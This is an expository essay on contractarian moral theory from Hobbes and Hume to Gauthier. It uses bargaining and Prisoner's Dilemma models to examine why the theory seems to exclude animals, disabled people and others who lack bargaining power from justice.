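# Contractarian morality and the exclusion of parties without bargaining power

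## What does it mean to ground morality in mutual advantage?

Contractarianism is the view that moral duties are the terms self-interested agents would accept because each expects to gain. Under a duty not to steal, for example, each person gives up the chance to rob his neighbours in exchange for security against being robbed by them. If he values that security more than the loot, he has a reason to accept the rule, and so does everyone else in his position. Thomas Hobbes gave the view its classic modern form in the seventeenth century, and David Gauthier worked out the most influential recent version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). When philosophers use the same idea as a theory of justice, they call it justice as mutual advantage.

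If a person's duties rest on what he gains from other people's cooperation, he seems to owe nothing to those who can neither help nor hurt him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* lists the severely disabled, the global poor and animals as groups the theory threatens to exclude from justice, and notes that some critics find this completely unacceptable.

Modern contractarians treat the agreement as hypothetical, as Eggers (2017) stresses in *Applied ethics*. A rule is justified if rational people would accept it, given the chance to decide. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. That would be a serious objection if the duty came from a promise, but contractarians derive it from interest. People should keep the rule because doing so is a means to what they already want, and imagining the agreement is a way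 to check that this holds for everyone at once. Being unable to sign a contract therefore does not by itself put anyone outside morality, since one can still ask what a comatose patient would agree to. Parties are excluded when nobody else would have a reason to agree to terms with them.

### Contractarians and contractualists

Contractualism has a similar name but a different starting point. It holds that moral duties are principles people could justify to one another as equals, whatever their power. John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon are its best-known modern defenders. In both views, people want to justify their conduct to others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* distinguishes the views by why people want this. For the contractarian, the reason is strategic, because a good justification gets other people to do what serves one's own interests. For the contractualist,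 the desire is intrinsic to being a moral agent, so it remains even when the other person has nothing to offer.

Writers use the labels inconsistently. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, applies "contractarianism" to the whole group of views, including those of Rawls and Scanlon. Moehler, in *Contractarianism*, distinguishes a further related view, moral conventionalism, which he traces to David Hume. On this view, moral rules grow out of people's actual dealings with one another, without an imagined contract.

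People who prefer contractarianism, the harsher theory, do so mostly because it assumes less. In Plato's *Republic*, the character Glaucon describes morality as a compromise between doing wrong without punishment and suffering wrong without redress. He imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible and predicts that nobody who owned one would stay honest. A contractualist can tell the ring's owner that he is failing to respect others as equals, but a man who cares only about himself gives that no weight. The contractarian tries to show him that he does better by his own standards if he accepts moral rules along with everyone else. Gauthier's stated aim was to derive morality from "the non-moral premisses of rational choice".

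Moehler adds a political reason. Some societies contain liberals, people with illiberal moral codes, and people with no moral commitments in the usual sense, and these groups share no ideal of fairness that a theory could start from. If they all want lasting peace, a theory that treats moral rules purely as a means to that goal can still address them all.

These advantages are real but smaller than they first look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Anita Superson's point that Gauthier answers only the sceptic who asks why he should act morally, not the one who acts morally but sees no need for moral motives, or the one who denies that there are any moral truths. Contractarians assume narrowly selfish agents partly so that their conclusions will hold for everybody, but Eggers objects that people with wider concerns might not agree to the same rules. Glaucon's agents compromise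 because they are typically not strong enough to dominate others entirely, so his argument gives an agent who is strong enough no reason to compromise.

### The surplus and the disagreement point

Suppose there are two farmers, Strong and Weak. Alone, Strong grows 10 units of food a year and Weak grows 2. Working together, they grow 16.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, here 10 for Strong and 2 for Weak. Both measure their gains from this baseline. The cooperative surplus is how much more the parties produce together than they would have in total without agreement, which is 16 − (10 + 2) = 4. If they split the surplus equally, Strong ends up with 12 and Weak with 4.

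The two farmers bargain over the surplus, the 4 units that cooperation adds to what they would get separately. Strong would refuse to divide the whole harvest equally, because he would get 8 and he can get 10 without a deal. Any division between 10 for Strong with 6 for Weak, and 14 for Strong with 2 for Weak, leaves neither worse off than no deal. Philosophers have proposed several rules for picking a point in that range, the simplest of which is to split the surplus equally. Under any of these rules, Strong still ends up with more than Weak because he started with more. Rawls thought that a contract with no limits on the starting position might yield only the principle "to each according to his threat advantage".

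Now suppose that together they grow only 12, so there is no surplus. Strong will not take less than 10 and Weak will not take less than 2, which uses up the whole harvest. As long as neither can hurt the other, neither gains from an agreement, and on the contractarian view they have no duties to each other.

### Why agents who cheat do worse

A deal that benefits both sides can still fail, because each may benefit more by breaking it. Suppose Strong and Weak agree to work the common field for a season and split the surplus equally, but each can secretly work less and take some of the crop. If only one cheats, the cheating destroys part of the surplus and the total falls to 14, but the cheat still gains more than by keeping the deal. If both cheat, the surplus vanishes. The table lists Strong's payoff first.

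| | Weak complies | Weak cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Strong complies | 12, 4 | 9, 5 |
| Strong cheats | 13, 1 | 10, 2 |

If Weak complies, Strong gets 12 by complying and 13 by cheating. If Weak cheats, Strong gets 9 by complying and 10 by cheating. So Strong gains one unit by cheating, whatever Weak does. The same is true for Weak, who by cheating gets 5 instead of 4 if Strong complies, and 2 instead of 1 if Strong cheats. If each does what is best for himself, both cheat, and Strong gets 10 and Weak gets 2, the same as with no agreement. If both complied, they would get 12 and 4, which is two units more for each.

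This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each does better to confess whatever the other does, though both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of each player's payoffs, which are highest for cheating alone (the temptation), then for joint compliance (the reward), then for joint cheating (the punishment), and lowest for complying alone (the "sucker" payoff). Only each player's own ranking matters, so the structure holds even between very unequal parties. It also occurs in ordinary trade, as when Bill has a blue cap and prefers a red one, Rose has a red cap and prefers a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. Each does better to keep his or her own cap whatever the other does, yet both prefer a swap to no swap.

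For contractarians, the dilemma explains why morality is useful, but it is also their hardest problem. They can easily show that both farmers gain if both comply, but it is much harder to show that either has a selfish reason to comply when the time comes. Gauthier's answer appeals to the kind of agent it is in one's interest to be. A more familiar answer relies on repeated interaction.

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth now. With a factor of 0.9, 10 units next year are worth 9 today, and 10 units the year after are worth 8.1. The more patient the agent, the closer the factor is to 1. Suppose the farmers renew their deal every year with no fixed end, and each follows the strategy game theorists call GRIM, which is to comply until the other cheats and then never comply again. If Strong cheats, he gains 1 unit this year but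 loses 2 units in every later year, because he drops permanently from 12 to 10. With a discount factor of δ, that loss is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 1 whenever δ is at least 1/3. The same calculation applies to Weak, so both farmers do better to comply if they value next year's food at more than a third of this year's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash observed in comments on the first experiments with the game, in the early 1950s, that GRIM can sustain cooperation when play has no fixed last round. He also saw that one can read the discounting equally well as a fixed chance that the relationship will end. A low discount factor may therefore mean that the parties are unlikely to meet again, rather than that they are impatient.

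Strong complies here because he would lose 2 units a year if Weak left. Without that loss, he would have no reason to comply, however patient he was.

### Three ways to lack bargaining power

Bargaining power is a party's ability to make others better off by cooperating or worse off by refusing. A party can lack it in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

One way to lack bargaining power is to have nothing to contribute. If Strong can grow 10 units alone, and he and a partner together still grow only 10, he loses every unit he gives the partner. Someone whose care takes more resources than he could ever contribute is in an even worse position, because including him leaves the others with less to share.

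A party can also lack bargaining power because it cannot resist or retaliate. Suppose Weak adds as much as before, but Strong can force him to work the field and take the harvest. If keeping Weak alive takes 2 units, Strong ends up with 14, against 12 under the agreement. Weak is productive but has no bargaining power, because he cannot withhold what he produces. Conversely, a neighbour who adds nothing to the harvest but could burn 3 units of Strong's crop makes peace worth 3 units to Strong, so a truce between them counts as a bargain. This kind of power is relative and can disappear. Taylor (2014), in *Grounding Animal Rights in Mutual Advantage Contractarianism*, gives the example of bees. Their stings may once have been enough to keep people out of their hives, but people then acquired equipment that made the stings harmless. On contractarian terms, the bees then lost any claim they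 could have had.

A party may also lack bargaining power because it cannot communicate or make commitments. Mosquitoes can make people worse off, and Taylor remarks that he would happily stop killing them, and even feed them, if they would all stop biting him. But mosquitoes cannot hold back in exchange for anything, so he gains nothing by sparing them. To have bargaining power, a party must be able to help or harm others depending on how they treat it, and the loss it can cause them must exceed what they gain by mistreating it.

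Peter Stemmer, a German contractarian, lists interests, power and reason as the conditions for belonging to the moral community, and he sometimes writes as if members must be able to grasp moral requirements as requirements. Eggers thinks this asks too much. A horse probably has no concept of a duty, yet it seems to treat people who feed it well differently from people who do not, and its owner can rely on that. On Eggers's analysis, reason matters only because a being that cannot govern its own behaviour has nothing dependable to offer, so power is the deciding condition. That seems right, and it explains why the usual quick argument against contractarianism, that animals and infants cannot sign contracts, is beside the point.

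### Being a party and being protected

A being with no bargaining power may still be protected. G. R. Grice, whose 1967 argument Eggers revives, thought a being could gain protection either as a party to the agreement or because the parties care about it. Grice thought that children under ten lack the power to be parties. But many adults care what happens to children and will insist on rules about how others treat them.

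Taylor holds that under "protectorate status", people owe the resulting duty to the protector. The duty is indirect because it concerns one being but is owed to another. If the protector dies or loses his own power, the protection ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more generous proposal by Andrew Cohen. Under it, Bob will make a deal with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog Rosko, meaning that she owes Rosko something for his own sake. Once she agrees, she wrongs both Rosko and Bob if she hurts the dog.

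Cohen's version gives Rosko more, but it still depends on Bob caring about the dog and Jane wanting something from Bob. Many contractarians will not grant even the first condition, because their theories assume agents who take no interest in one another's interests. Suppose Weak has a sister who grows nothing, and he refuses to join Strong unless she gets one unit of food. Strong can accept a division of 11 for himself, 4 for Weak and 1 for the sister, because 11 is still more than 10. If Strong then finds an equally good partner with no sister, he no longer has any reason to feed Weak's sister.

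## Why did Hobbes and Hume tie justice to rough equality of power?

The idea that the strong have no reason to be just to the weak is much older than modern contract theory. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon says that a man strong enough to do wrong and get away with it would be mad to accept the compromise of justice. Around 300 BC, the Greek philosopher Epicurus described justice as a pact neither to harm nor to suffer harm, and concluded that nothing is just or unjust in relation to animals that cannot make such a pact, or to peoples who cannot or will not make one.

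Glaucon's strong man has no need of the pact, although he could make it. Epicurus's animals are left out because they cannot make a pact, even though they might well need one. Hobbes used both ideas, while Hume relied mainly on the one about strength.

### Hobbes on the power to kill

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argues that people are equal by nature, meaning that they are about equally dangerous. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining others who face the same threat. He thinks people are even more equal in mind than in body, and takes nearly everyone's satisfaction with their own share of wisdom as a sign of this.

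At first this equality leads to conflict. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want something they cannot share, each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Anyone who plants a field can expect others to join forces and take it from him, and the new owners then face the same danger. The safest course for each person is to strike first. This leads to a war of all against all, in which nobody farms because nobody can count on keeping the harvest.

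According to Hobbes, everyone in the state of nature has a right to everything, including other people's bodies. A right in his sense is a liberty, meaning only that nothing obliges you to hold back. Peace becomes possible when people give up this right, which they do only in return for a similar concession or some other good they hope to get. Injustice is breaking such an agreement, so nothing is unjust where no agreement has been made.

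The equality of power that Hobbes relies on can be very rough because people have so much to lose. Suppose a strong man can take 2 units of food from his neighbour, and he values his own life at 100 units. If there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the neighbour or the neighbour's friends will kill him for it, his expected loss is greater than his gain. A weaker neighbour can therefore deter him by being only slightly dangerous. But if the chance falls to zero, and he has nothing else to fear or gain from the neighbour, he has no reason to hold back.

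Hobbes discusses that extreme in Part II of *Leviathan*, where he explains by what right God rules. He says everyone by nature had a right to reign over everyone else, but nobody could enforce it, so people gave it up for their own safety. If there had been a man of irresistible power, there would have been "no reason, why he should not by that Power have ruled". He might also have defended the others, but at his own discretion. Hobbes thinks God is in this position and may afflict people simply because he is omnipotent, whether or not they have sinned. Hobbes had earlier translated Thucydides, in whose history Athenian envoys make a similar claim about the strong and the weak to the islanders of Melos.

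Hobbes excludes animals from justice for a different reason. He says in chapter 14 that nobody can make a covenant with them, because they do not understand speech and so can neither accept a right nor transfer one. In chapter 26 he adds that there is no law over children and madmen either, since they never had the power to make a covenant or to understand its consequences. All of them are excluded because they lack understanding, which can be true of the strong as well as the weak. A sovereign can still protect a child by forbidding his subjects to hurt it, but the subjects then owe their obedience to him rather than to the child.

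The claim that the weakest can kill the strongest is also false of some people. A newborn cannot do it, and neither can an adult who is unable to move. They might find allies, but allies need a reason to join, and those who most need help often have little to offer in return. They are left to rely on the free gift, which Hobbes distinguishes sharply from contract. He says that in a contract I merit what I receive "by virtue of my own power and the contractor's need", whereas with a gift I depend on the giver's kindness.

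In chapter 15 of Leviathan, Hobbes argues that even if nature made people unequal, they should acknowledge one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. This reason applies only to people whose refusal would mean more war, so it does not protect someone whose refusal the others could ignore.

### Hume's test of usefulness

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that public usefulness is the only source of justice, by which he mainly means rules of property. In a series of thought experiments, he changes one feature of human life at a time and asks whether rules of justice would still do any good.

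Hume first imagines a world without scarcity. If nature supplied everything people could want, nobody would bother to divide goods into mine and yours, since anyone who lost something could easily replace it. Ordinary practice supports him, because people leave air and water unowned where both are plentiful. Hume then imagines a world without selfishness. If everyone cared as much about their neighbours' interests as their own, boundary stones and promises would have no purpose. He thinks close families come near to this.

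He also considers the opposite extreme of each condition. After a shipwreck, or in a city starving under siege, people may seize what they need to survive without asking who owns it, because the rules of justice no longer keep them alive. A good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword, whoever it belongs to, because nobody else will follow the rules. Rawls later gave the name "circumstances of justice" to the conditions under which rules of justice are possible and useful. Moderate scarcity and limited generosity are the two that almost everyone takes from Hume.

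Hume then removes equality of power by imagining that we live among creatures who are rational but so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could not resist us, and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment", however badly we provoked them. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would be under no restraint of justice towards them. They could own nothing against our will and would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Hume says our dealings with them would not be society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

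Rules of property would be useless to everyone in a world of unlimited plenty, but they would be extremely useful to Hume's creatures. Hume calls justice "totally useless" in the creatures' case because "no inconvenience ever results" from the exercise of so secure a power. That is true only for those who hold the power. Since he set out to explain justice by its usefulness to the public, he must either leave the creatures out of the public or explain why their gain does not count.

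Hume thinks animals are plainly in the position of the weak creatures, but he is more critical when people are treated this way. He says Europeans were tempted to "imagine" themselves as far above the Indians as people are above animals, and so threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His use of "imagine" suggests that they were mistaken. Even if they had been right, his principle would still have required them to treat the Indians gently. He also says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery. Men acting together have enough bodily force to maintain this "severe tyranny", but women are commonly able to break up the alliance through charm and persuasion and share in the rights of society.

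Hume's remark has the uncomfortable implication that women owe their rights to their success in dividing men. If they had failed, he could still have called the men cruel, but it is hard to see on what grounds he could have called them unjust. The remark also exposes a gap in Hobbes's argument from alliances, because the strong can combine just as the weak can combine against one strong man. Two groups can be very unequal in power even if any member of one could kill any member of the other.

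### Resentment that costs something

In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume had listed only scarcity and selfishness as conditions of justice. The philosopher Annette Baier believes he added the third because he was thinking about women. In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), she points out that he had defended strict rules of chastity for women in the *Treatise*, arguing that men need to know which children are theirs. That raised the question of whether women were parties to these rules or men had made them among themselves.

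Baier reads the relevant equality as the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. For Hume, resentment is the passion that makes an injured creature want the offender punished. His weak creatures are rational, so they can resent how their masters treat them, but they are excluded because their resentment has no effect on the masters. This reading also fits Hobbes's weak man, who is a threat even though he would lose a fair fight, and it explains why a group's standing can change. If the creatures found a way to strike back or stop work, they could demand a place in the convention.

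Thomas Reid, an early critic of Hume, objected that resentment already involves the idea of injustice, because to resent an act is to see it as a wrong. If Reid is right, Hume cannot use resentment to mark where justice begins. Hume has a fair answer, since he thinks resentment comes directly from nature and so doesn't require a rule, as when a dog bites a man who kicked it.

Baier finds a different weakness, which is that Hume seems to assume a convention covers only those who helped make it. Children do not make laws, but the laws adults agree on can still give them rights. She thinks the most charitable reading is that the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to protect them. That claim is much easier to defend, but it is a prediction about how the strong will behave, and it does not show that they do no injustice when they leave the weak unprotected.

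### What humanity gives and what it withholds

The virtue of humanity, by which Hume means a disinterested preference for the happiness of others over their misery, does give his creatures some moral protection. Cruise, in *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice*, attributes to Hume the view that justice requires me to follow the rules of a convention only when the other participants do too, whereas my duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond need not depend on any convention. Humanity is more generous than justice in this respect, because the creatures cannot lose its protection by failing to reciprocate.

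The weaker creatures in Hume's example have no claim that could limit what the stronger party takes. Suppose one of them has dried a store of fruit for the winter, and a man wants it. If the fruit belonged to his neighbour, he would have to leave it alone, and a court could make him return it if he took it. With the creature, he only has to be kind. He can take the fruit and feed the creature from his own kitchen. The creature may have preferred to keep its fruit and feed itself, but on Hume's account he has done it no injustice. Critics have also used this distinction between kindness and justice in recent debates, for example against the contractarian Peter Vanderschraaf.

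Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, concludes that what Hume calls humanity does not protect the weak well enough. People can sympathise with any feeling creature, but they mostly act for those close to them, and not always even then. Hume writes that we are "naturally very limited in our kindness and affection". Gentle treatment also leaves the inequality of power unchanged and does not require the strong to put even a vital interest of the weak ahead of their own.

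The strong also decide what is good for the weak. Zagorac illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which space travellers find a less advanced people whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The people understand the danger but refuse to leave, so the travellers move them by force to a planet where they will live just as well. The travellers act out of humanity, but if the people had a right to decide for themselves, kindness alone would not justify the move.

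Zagorac goes too far in calling the protection optional. Hume says we would be "bound" to treat the creatures gently, and he regards some acts of benevolence, such as a father's care for his children, as duties. But this duty would protect the creatures only weakly, because the people who owe it would decide how much it requires.

### Is equal power a condition of justice?

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry attacked Hume's claim that justice applies only between parties of roughly equal power. Most people think a main purpose of justice is to protect the weak from the strong. If so, justice is most needed where power is very unequal, and a theory that doesn't apply it there is badly mistaken. Barry traces the mistake to the argument from mutual advantage, which he finds in Glaucon, Hume and Rawls. *Someone Else's Shoes*, in the London Review of Books,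 explains the equality condition by saying that without it the stronger party could always refuse to cooperate. That is a good reason to doubt that the strong will behave justly, but their refusal could still be unjust, just as robbery is unjust even when the robber is certain to escape.

Barry also applies the theory to humans as the weaker party. According to Zagorac, he imagines that we meet a species with much more advanced technology and argues that, on Hume's view, justice would end at once, even among humans. The claim about justice among humans seems wrong. Hume says only that the weaker creatures could own nothing against their masters. They would still gain by not robbing one another, for as long as the masters let them keep anything. The rest of the example is harder to answer, since few people would agree that they had lost every right against the newcomers as soon as the newcomers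 arrived.

Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, argues against Barry and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that Hume does not make mutual advantage part of the circumstances of justice. According to Zagorac, Hope thinks rough equality draws attention to how people depend on one another. Another passage in Hume supports this reading. Shortly after discussing the weak creatures, he imagines humans who can each survive and reproduce entirely alone, and says that they too would be incapable of justice. Physical strength cannot be all that matters to him either, because many animals are stronger than people and he still excludes them.

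If mutual dependence is the condition, nearly all humans meet it, but this reading does not fit Hume's weak creatures well. Their masters benefit from them, since the creatures obey orders and have possessions the masters want. A slave owner may even depend on his slaves for everything he eats. Like the farmer whose harvest Strong can take by force, Hume's creatures have plenty to contribute but cannot withhold it.

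Hope also takes the word "species" to mean that Hume did not believe any humans were so powerless. Jacqueline Taylor, another interpreter whom Zagorac cites, agrees that human beings can make their resentment felt, "except in extreme cases". Those exceptions matter because a person with a profound cognitive disability may be unable to retaliate against anyone who mistreats him, and most other people's ability to do so does not help him.

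A better reply separates how rules of justice begin from how far people can later extend them. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reads the passage as a discussion of the borders of an existing system of justice. Hume thinks self-interest first leads people to set up rules of property. Once the rules exist, though, people value them morally because they are useful to society, which people care about for its own sake. Hume also describes how justice spreads from families to larger societies, and then to dealings between societies, as people come to see how useful it is. On this view, unequal power explains why the strong may never start to treat the weak justly, but the strong can still extend their rules to the weak later if they come to see that as a public good.

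Limongi adds that, in Hume's theory, sympathy makes us feel to some degree the resentment of any creature we live among, so no real creature is as powerless as the ones Hume imagines. This argument is less convincing. Hume names compassion and kindness as the only check on the masters, yet still denies that they owe the creatures justice. He must therefore mean something worse for the masters than a pang of sympathy when he writes of the effects of resentment.

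The reply about extending the rules is the best one available to Hume, because it allows justice to protect the weak. Contractarians cannot easily use it, because it relies on people approving of a rule that is good for society even when they would do better without it. Hobbes holds that every voluntary act aims at some good for the person who does it, and he describes a gift made out of pity as an attempt to relieve the giver's own pain. Someone with these motives might feed a weak neighbour out of pity, but he has no reason to give the neighbour a right to be fed in future, when he may feel no pity.

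## How does Gauthier derive morality from self-interest, and who drops out?

In *Leviathan*, a character Hobbes calls the Fool says it is reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so pays. Hobbes's answer was a sovereign strong enough to make cheating too dangerous. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) says Gauthier wants to give the Fool a moral answer instead of a political one. Gauthier tries to show that people who reason well about their own interests will keep their agreements even without a sovereign.

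### From preference to bargain

Gauthier starts from economists' account of value, in which something has value for a person to the extent that she prefers it. She acts rationally when she does what best satisfies her preferences. Svejda (2010) explains in *Irrelevance and Evaluation* that those preferences may include other people's happiness. On this account, I have a reason to help you only if I want you to be happy. Gauthier builds his argument for people who lack such preferences, whom the political theorist Margaret Moore describes as "non-tuist".

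Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, argued that such people could do without morality in a perfectly competitive market. Each person there seeks only his own gain, yet voluntary exchange leads to an outcome that nobody could improve for himself without making someone else worse off. Adam Smith compared this process to an invisible hand. Real markets often fall short of this outcome. For example, several factory owners may each save money by leaving their smoke unfiltered, even though all of them would gladly have paid to keep the air they breathe clean. Gauthier wrote that where the Invisible Hand fails, morality takes over as a "Visible Foot". It consists of the limits on their own conduct that all would accept to get the benefits they miss when each pursues his own gain.

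Many different sets of limits would benefit everyone, so Gauthier needs a rule for choosing among them. He compares each person's gain with the most that person could have gained if everyone else received only their disagreement payoffs. If d is a person's disagreement payoff, m the most they could get and u what they actually get, their relative gain is (u − d)/(m − d). As Koons (1994) states the rule, the bargainers choose the division that makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible. Between two people, this normally means that both have the same relative gain.

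For the two farmers and their surplus of 4 units, the rule gives an equal split, because each could gain at most 4 and gets half of that. The gains become unequal when one party can benefit more from the surplus than the other. Suppose the farmers together earn 10 days' use of an ox. A day's ploughing adds 1 unit of food on Strong's large farm but only 0.4 on Weak's small one, so Strong could gain at most 10 and Weak at most 4. Gauthier's rule gives each of them five days, so Strong gains 5 and Weak gains 2. If they equalised their gains in food instead, Strong would have the ox for less than three days, and each would gain about 2.9.

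Gauthier defends the rule by arguing that equally rational bargainers will each refuse to give up a larger fraction of their possible gain than they could expect anyone else to give up. Uzan-Milofsky objects that people so ready to seek mutual advantage already have equal bargaining power, so Gauthier has assumed the impartiality he claims to derive. The objection is a good one, but this equality helps only those who have something to bargain over. Gauthier lets people claim only gains they help to produce, since the others would do better to leave out anyone who demanded more. A person who adds nothing therefore has no possible gain, and the rule gives that person nothing.

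### Keeping a bargain when cheating pays

Even if everyone agrees on fair terms, the Fool will break them when it suits him. He is what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever benefits him most. Gauthier contrasts him with the constrained maximiser, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when cheating would benefit him more. But if a constrained maximiser expects the other party to cheat, he cheats too, to avoid being taken advantage of.

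This disposition goes beyond the patience that makes the farmers cooperate year after year. Suppose both know this season is their last together. Neither can threaten to stop cooperating next year, so a straightforward maximiser will cheat. A constrained maximiser will keep the deal if he expects his partner to be one too.

Gauthier thinks a selfish person has reason to acquire this disposition because other people can partly see what he is like, and they cooperate with those they trust. A cheat gains more from each deal but is offered fewer of them. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with others. Second, it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it.

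According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), the part of Gauthier's theory that has met the most scepticism is the idea that self-interested agents would adopt a disposition that constrains their later choices. Gauthier also never specifies how they would do it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related doubt with a story in which an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button. For the next four hours, the button will dispose you to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it, take the money and go home, where your roommate solves part of a jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. It was rational to acquire the disposition, but tearing out your hair now looks pointless.

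Gauthier has a partial answer. Ed pays you for pressing the button and doesn't care what you do afterwards, whereas a partner who can read your character cooperates because of what he expects you to do later. If you were going to cheat him, he would probably have refused to deal with you. Gauthier also holds that a fully rational person can reflect on his standard of deliberation and change it. Still, once the partner has done his share, you would gain by cheating, and it isn't obvious why someone who cares only about his own gain should stick to the new standard. Uzan-Milofsky reports that from 1993 Gauthier no longer defended the details of his book, although he remained committed to the project.

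The agreement is also only hypothetical. Carlsmith grants that keeping a real commitment can be rational, but he asks why an egoist should follow terms he would have accepted in a situation he was never in. In 2013, Gauthier replied that living by such terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. An egoist may not care about that. Svejda adds that a bargainer with no society and no morality behind her would be so foreign to us that her choices would seem irrelevant to ours. Gauthier's more promising reply is that an egoist who ignores the terms will lose good partners, but this holds only if they can tell that he is an egoist.

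### How well must people see through one another?

Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", which Koons explains as meaning that each person has a reasonably good chance of identifying what type of agent the other is. A simple model shows how good that chance has to be. An agent gets 1 for exploiting a partner, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited. Suppose people meet partners at random, and let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

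When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other with probability p and cooperate. Otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, there is a probability q that he trusts him and suffers for it. Otherwise both defect. The average payoffs are then:

| | Against a constrained maximiser | Against a straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser gets | 1/3 + p/3 | 1/3 − q/3 |
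| Straightforward maximiser gets | 1/3 + 2q/3 | 1/3 |

Everyone meets a constrained maximiser with probability r and a straightforward one with probability 1 − r. A constrained maximiser can therefore expect 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3, and a straightforward maximiser can expect 1/3 + 2rq/3. The first amount is larger when

rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq.

Moving the q terms to the right gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives

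p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if p/q exceeds 3, meaning that they recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a constrained maximiser averages about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If q rises to 0.4, the constrained maximiser's average falls to 0.40 and the straightforward maximiser's rises to about 0.47.

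The required p/q never drops below 2, even when nearly everyone is honest. If people could not tell honest partners from cheats, they would trust both equally often, p/q would be no higher than 1, and cheating would always leave them better off. The requirement becomes much stricter as honest people become rarer, and p/q must exceed 11 when they make up a tenth of the population.

This matters because Gauthier wants to show what all rational people would choose, and r depends on what they choose. If p/q is 4, honesty is the better choice when more than a third of the population is already honest, and cheating is better when less than a third is. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but he argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single agent who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone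 is choosing at once, nobody can treat r as fixed. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier later decided that the Prisoner's Dilemma was the wrong starting point and that a theory of cooperation has to solve an assurance game, in which each party does best to cooperate as long as he can trust the other to do the same.

### People who cannot spot a cheat

The model uses one value of q for everybody, but some people are much easier to deceive than others. Suppose Weak believes whatever people tell him. Strong gets 1 by pretending to be honest with him and only 2/3 by being honest. The argument for becoming a constrained maximiser relied on one's partners seeing through the pretence, so it does not apply to Strong's dealings with Weak.

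Gauthier could reply that a person has one character, so Strong cannot cheat Weak without becoming a worse partner to everyone else. That may be true of many people, but the theory does not require it. If Strong always keeps faith with people who could catch him cheating, and cheats only those who could not, he is a safe partner for the first group. They have no selfish reason to avoid him, even if they know exactly how he treats Weak.

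Whether someone is protected therefore depends on who is dealing with him. Carlsmith points out that Bob may have moral status in relation to a clumsy con artist but none in relation to a skilled one. On this view, someone who gets better at hiding his intentions loses some of his duties, and someone who acquires a lie detector gains new claims on other people. These results are strange for a theory of morality, since most people think that deceiving a trusting person is worse than deceiving a suspicious one.

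People who contribute little are also easier to cheat profitably. If half the population is still honest and the other payoffs are unchanged, the condition becomes p/q > 1/g, where g is the amount by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. In the original model g is 1/3, so the ratio must exceed 3. If cooperation with a certain group adds only 1/15, the ratio must exceed 15. A person whose work adds little would have to be far better than average at spotting cheats to give others a reason to be honest with him. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may be worse than average at this, so he could lose protection even though he works and keeps his word.

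### Beyond the pale

Gauthier acknowledges that his theory leaves some people out. On page 17 of *Morals by Agreement*, he says that when two people are unequal, one may benefit most by coercing the other, and that his theory would then give the stronger no reason to refrain. People may still condemn the coercion, but he thinks they can appeal to a rationally grounded morality only where there is mutual benefit. On page 268, he places animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "beyond the pale" of a morality tied to mutuality.

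The later passage concerns beings who, Gauthier thinks, have nothing to offer in return. The earlier one also covers productive people who, like Weak, may be worth more to others as forced labour than as partners. Gauthier's Lockean proviso bars people from improving their bargaining position by harming others beforehand, but someone who has no wish to bargain may have no reason to follow it.

Carlsmith uses a story about two men, Big and Little, to show how far Gauthier's argument extends. Each man can either make one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. If both give, each gets two days instead of the one he would have if both kept their own. By Gauthier's argument, they should both give if they can read each other's intentions.

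Big could also burn Little alive, which would bring him three happy days. He cares only about himself, so he prefers this to the two happy days he would get from cooperation, and he burns Little.

Big could also get three days by taking Little's gift of two and keeping his own day. Gauthier's theory can answer this, because Little would probably see it coming and keep his day, leaving Big with one. But Big doesn't need Little's trust to burn him. Little can't withhold anything that would make burning him a bad choice, so it doesn't matter how well he can read Big's character.

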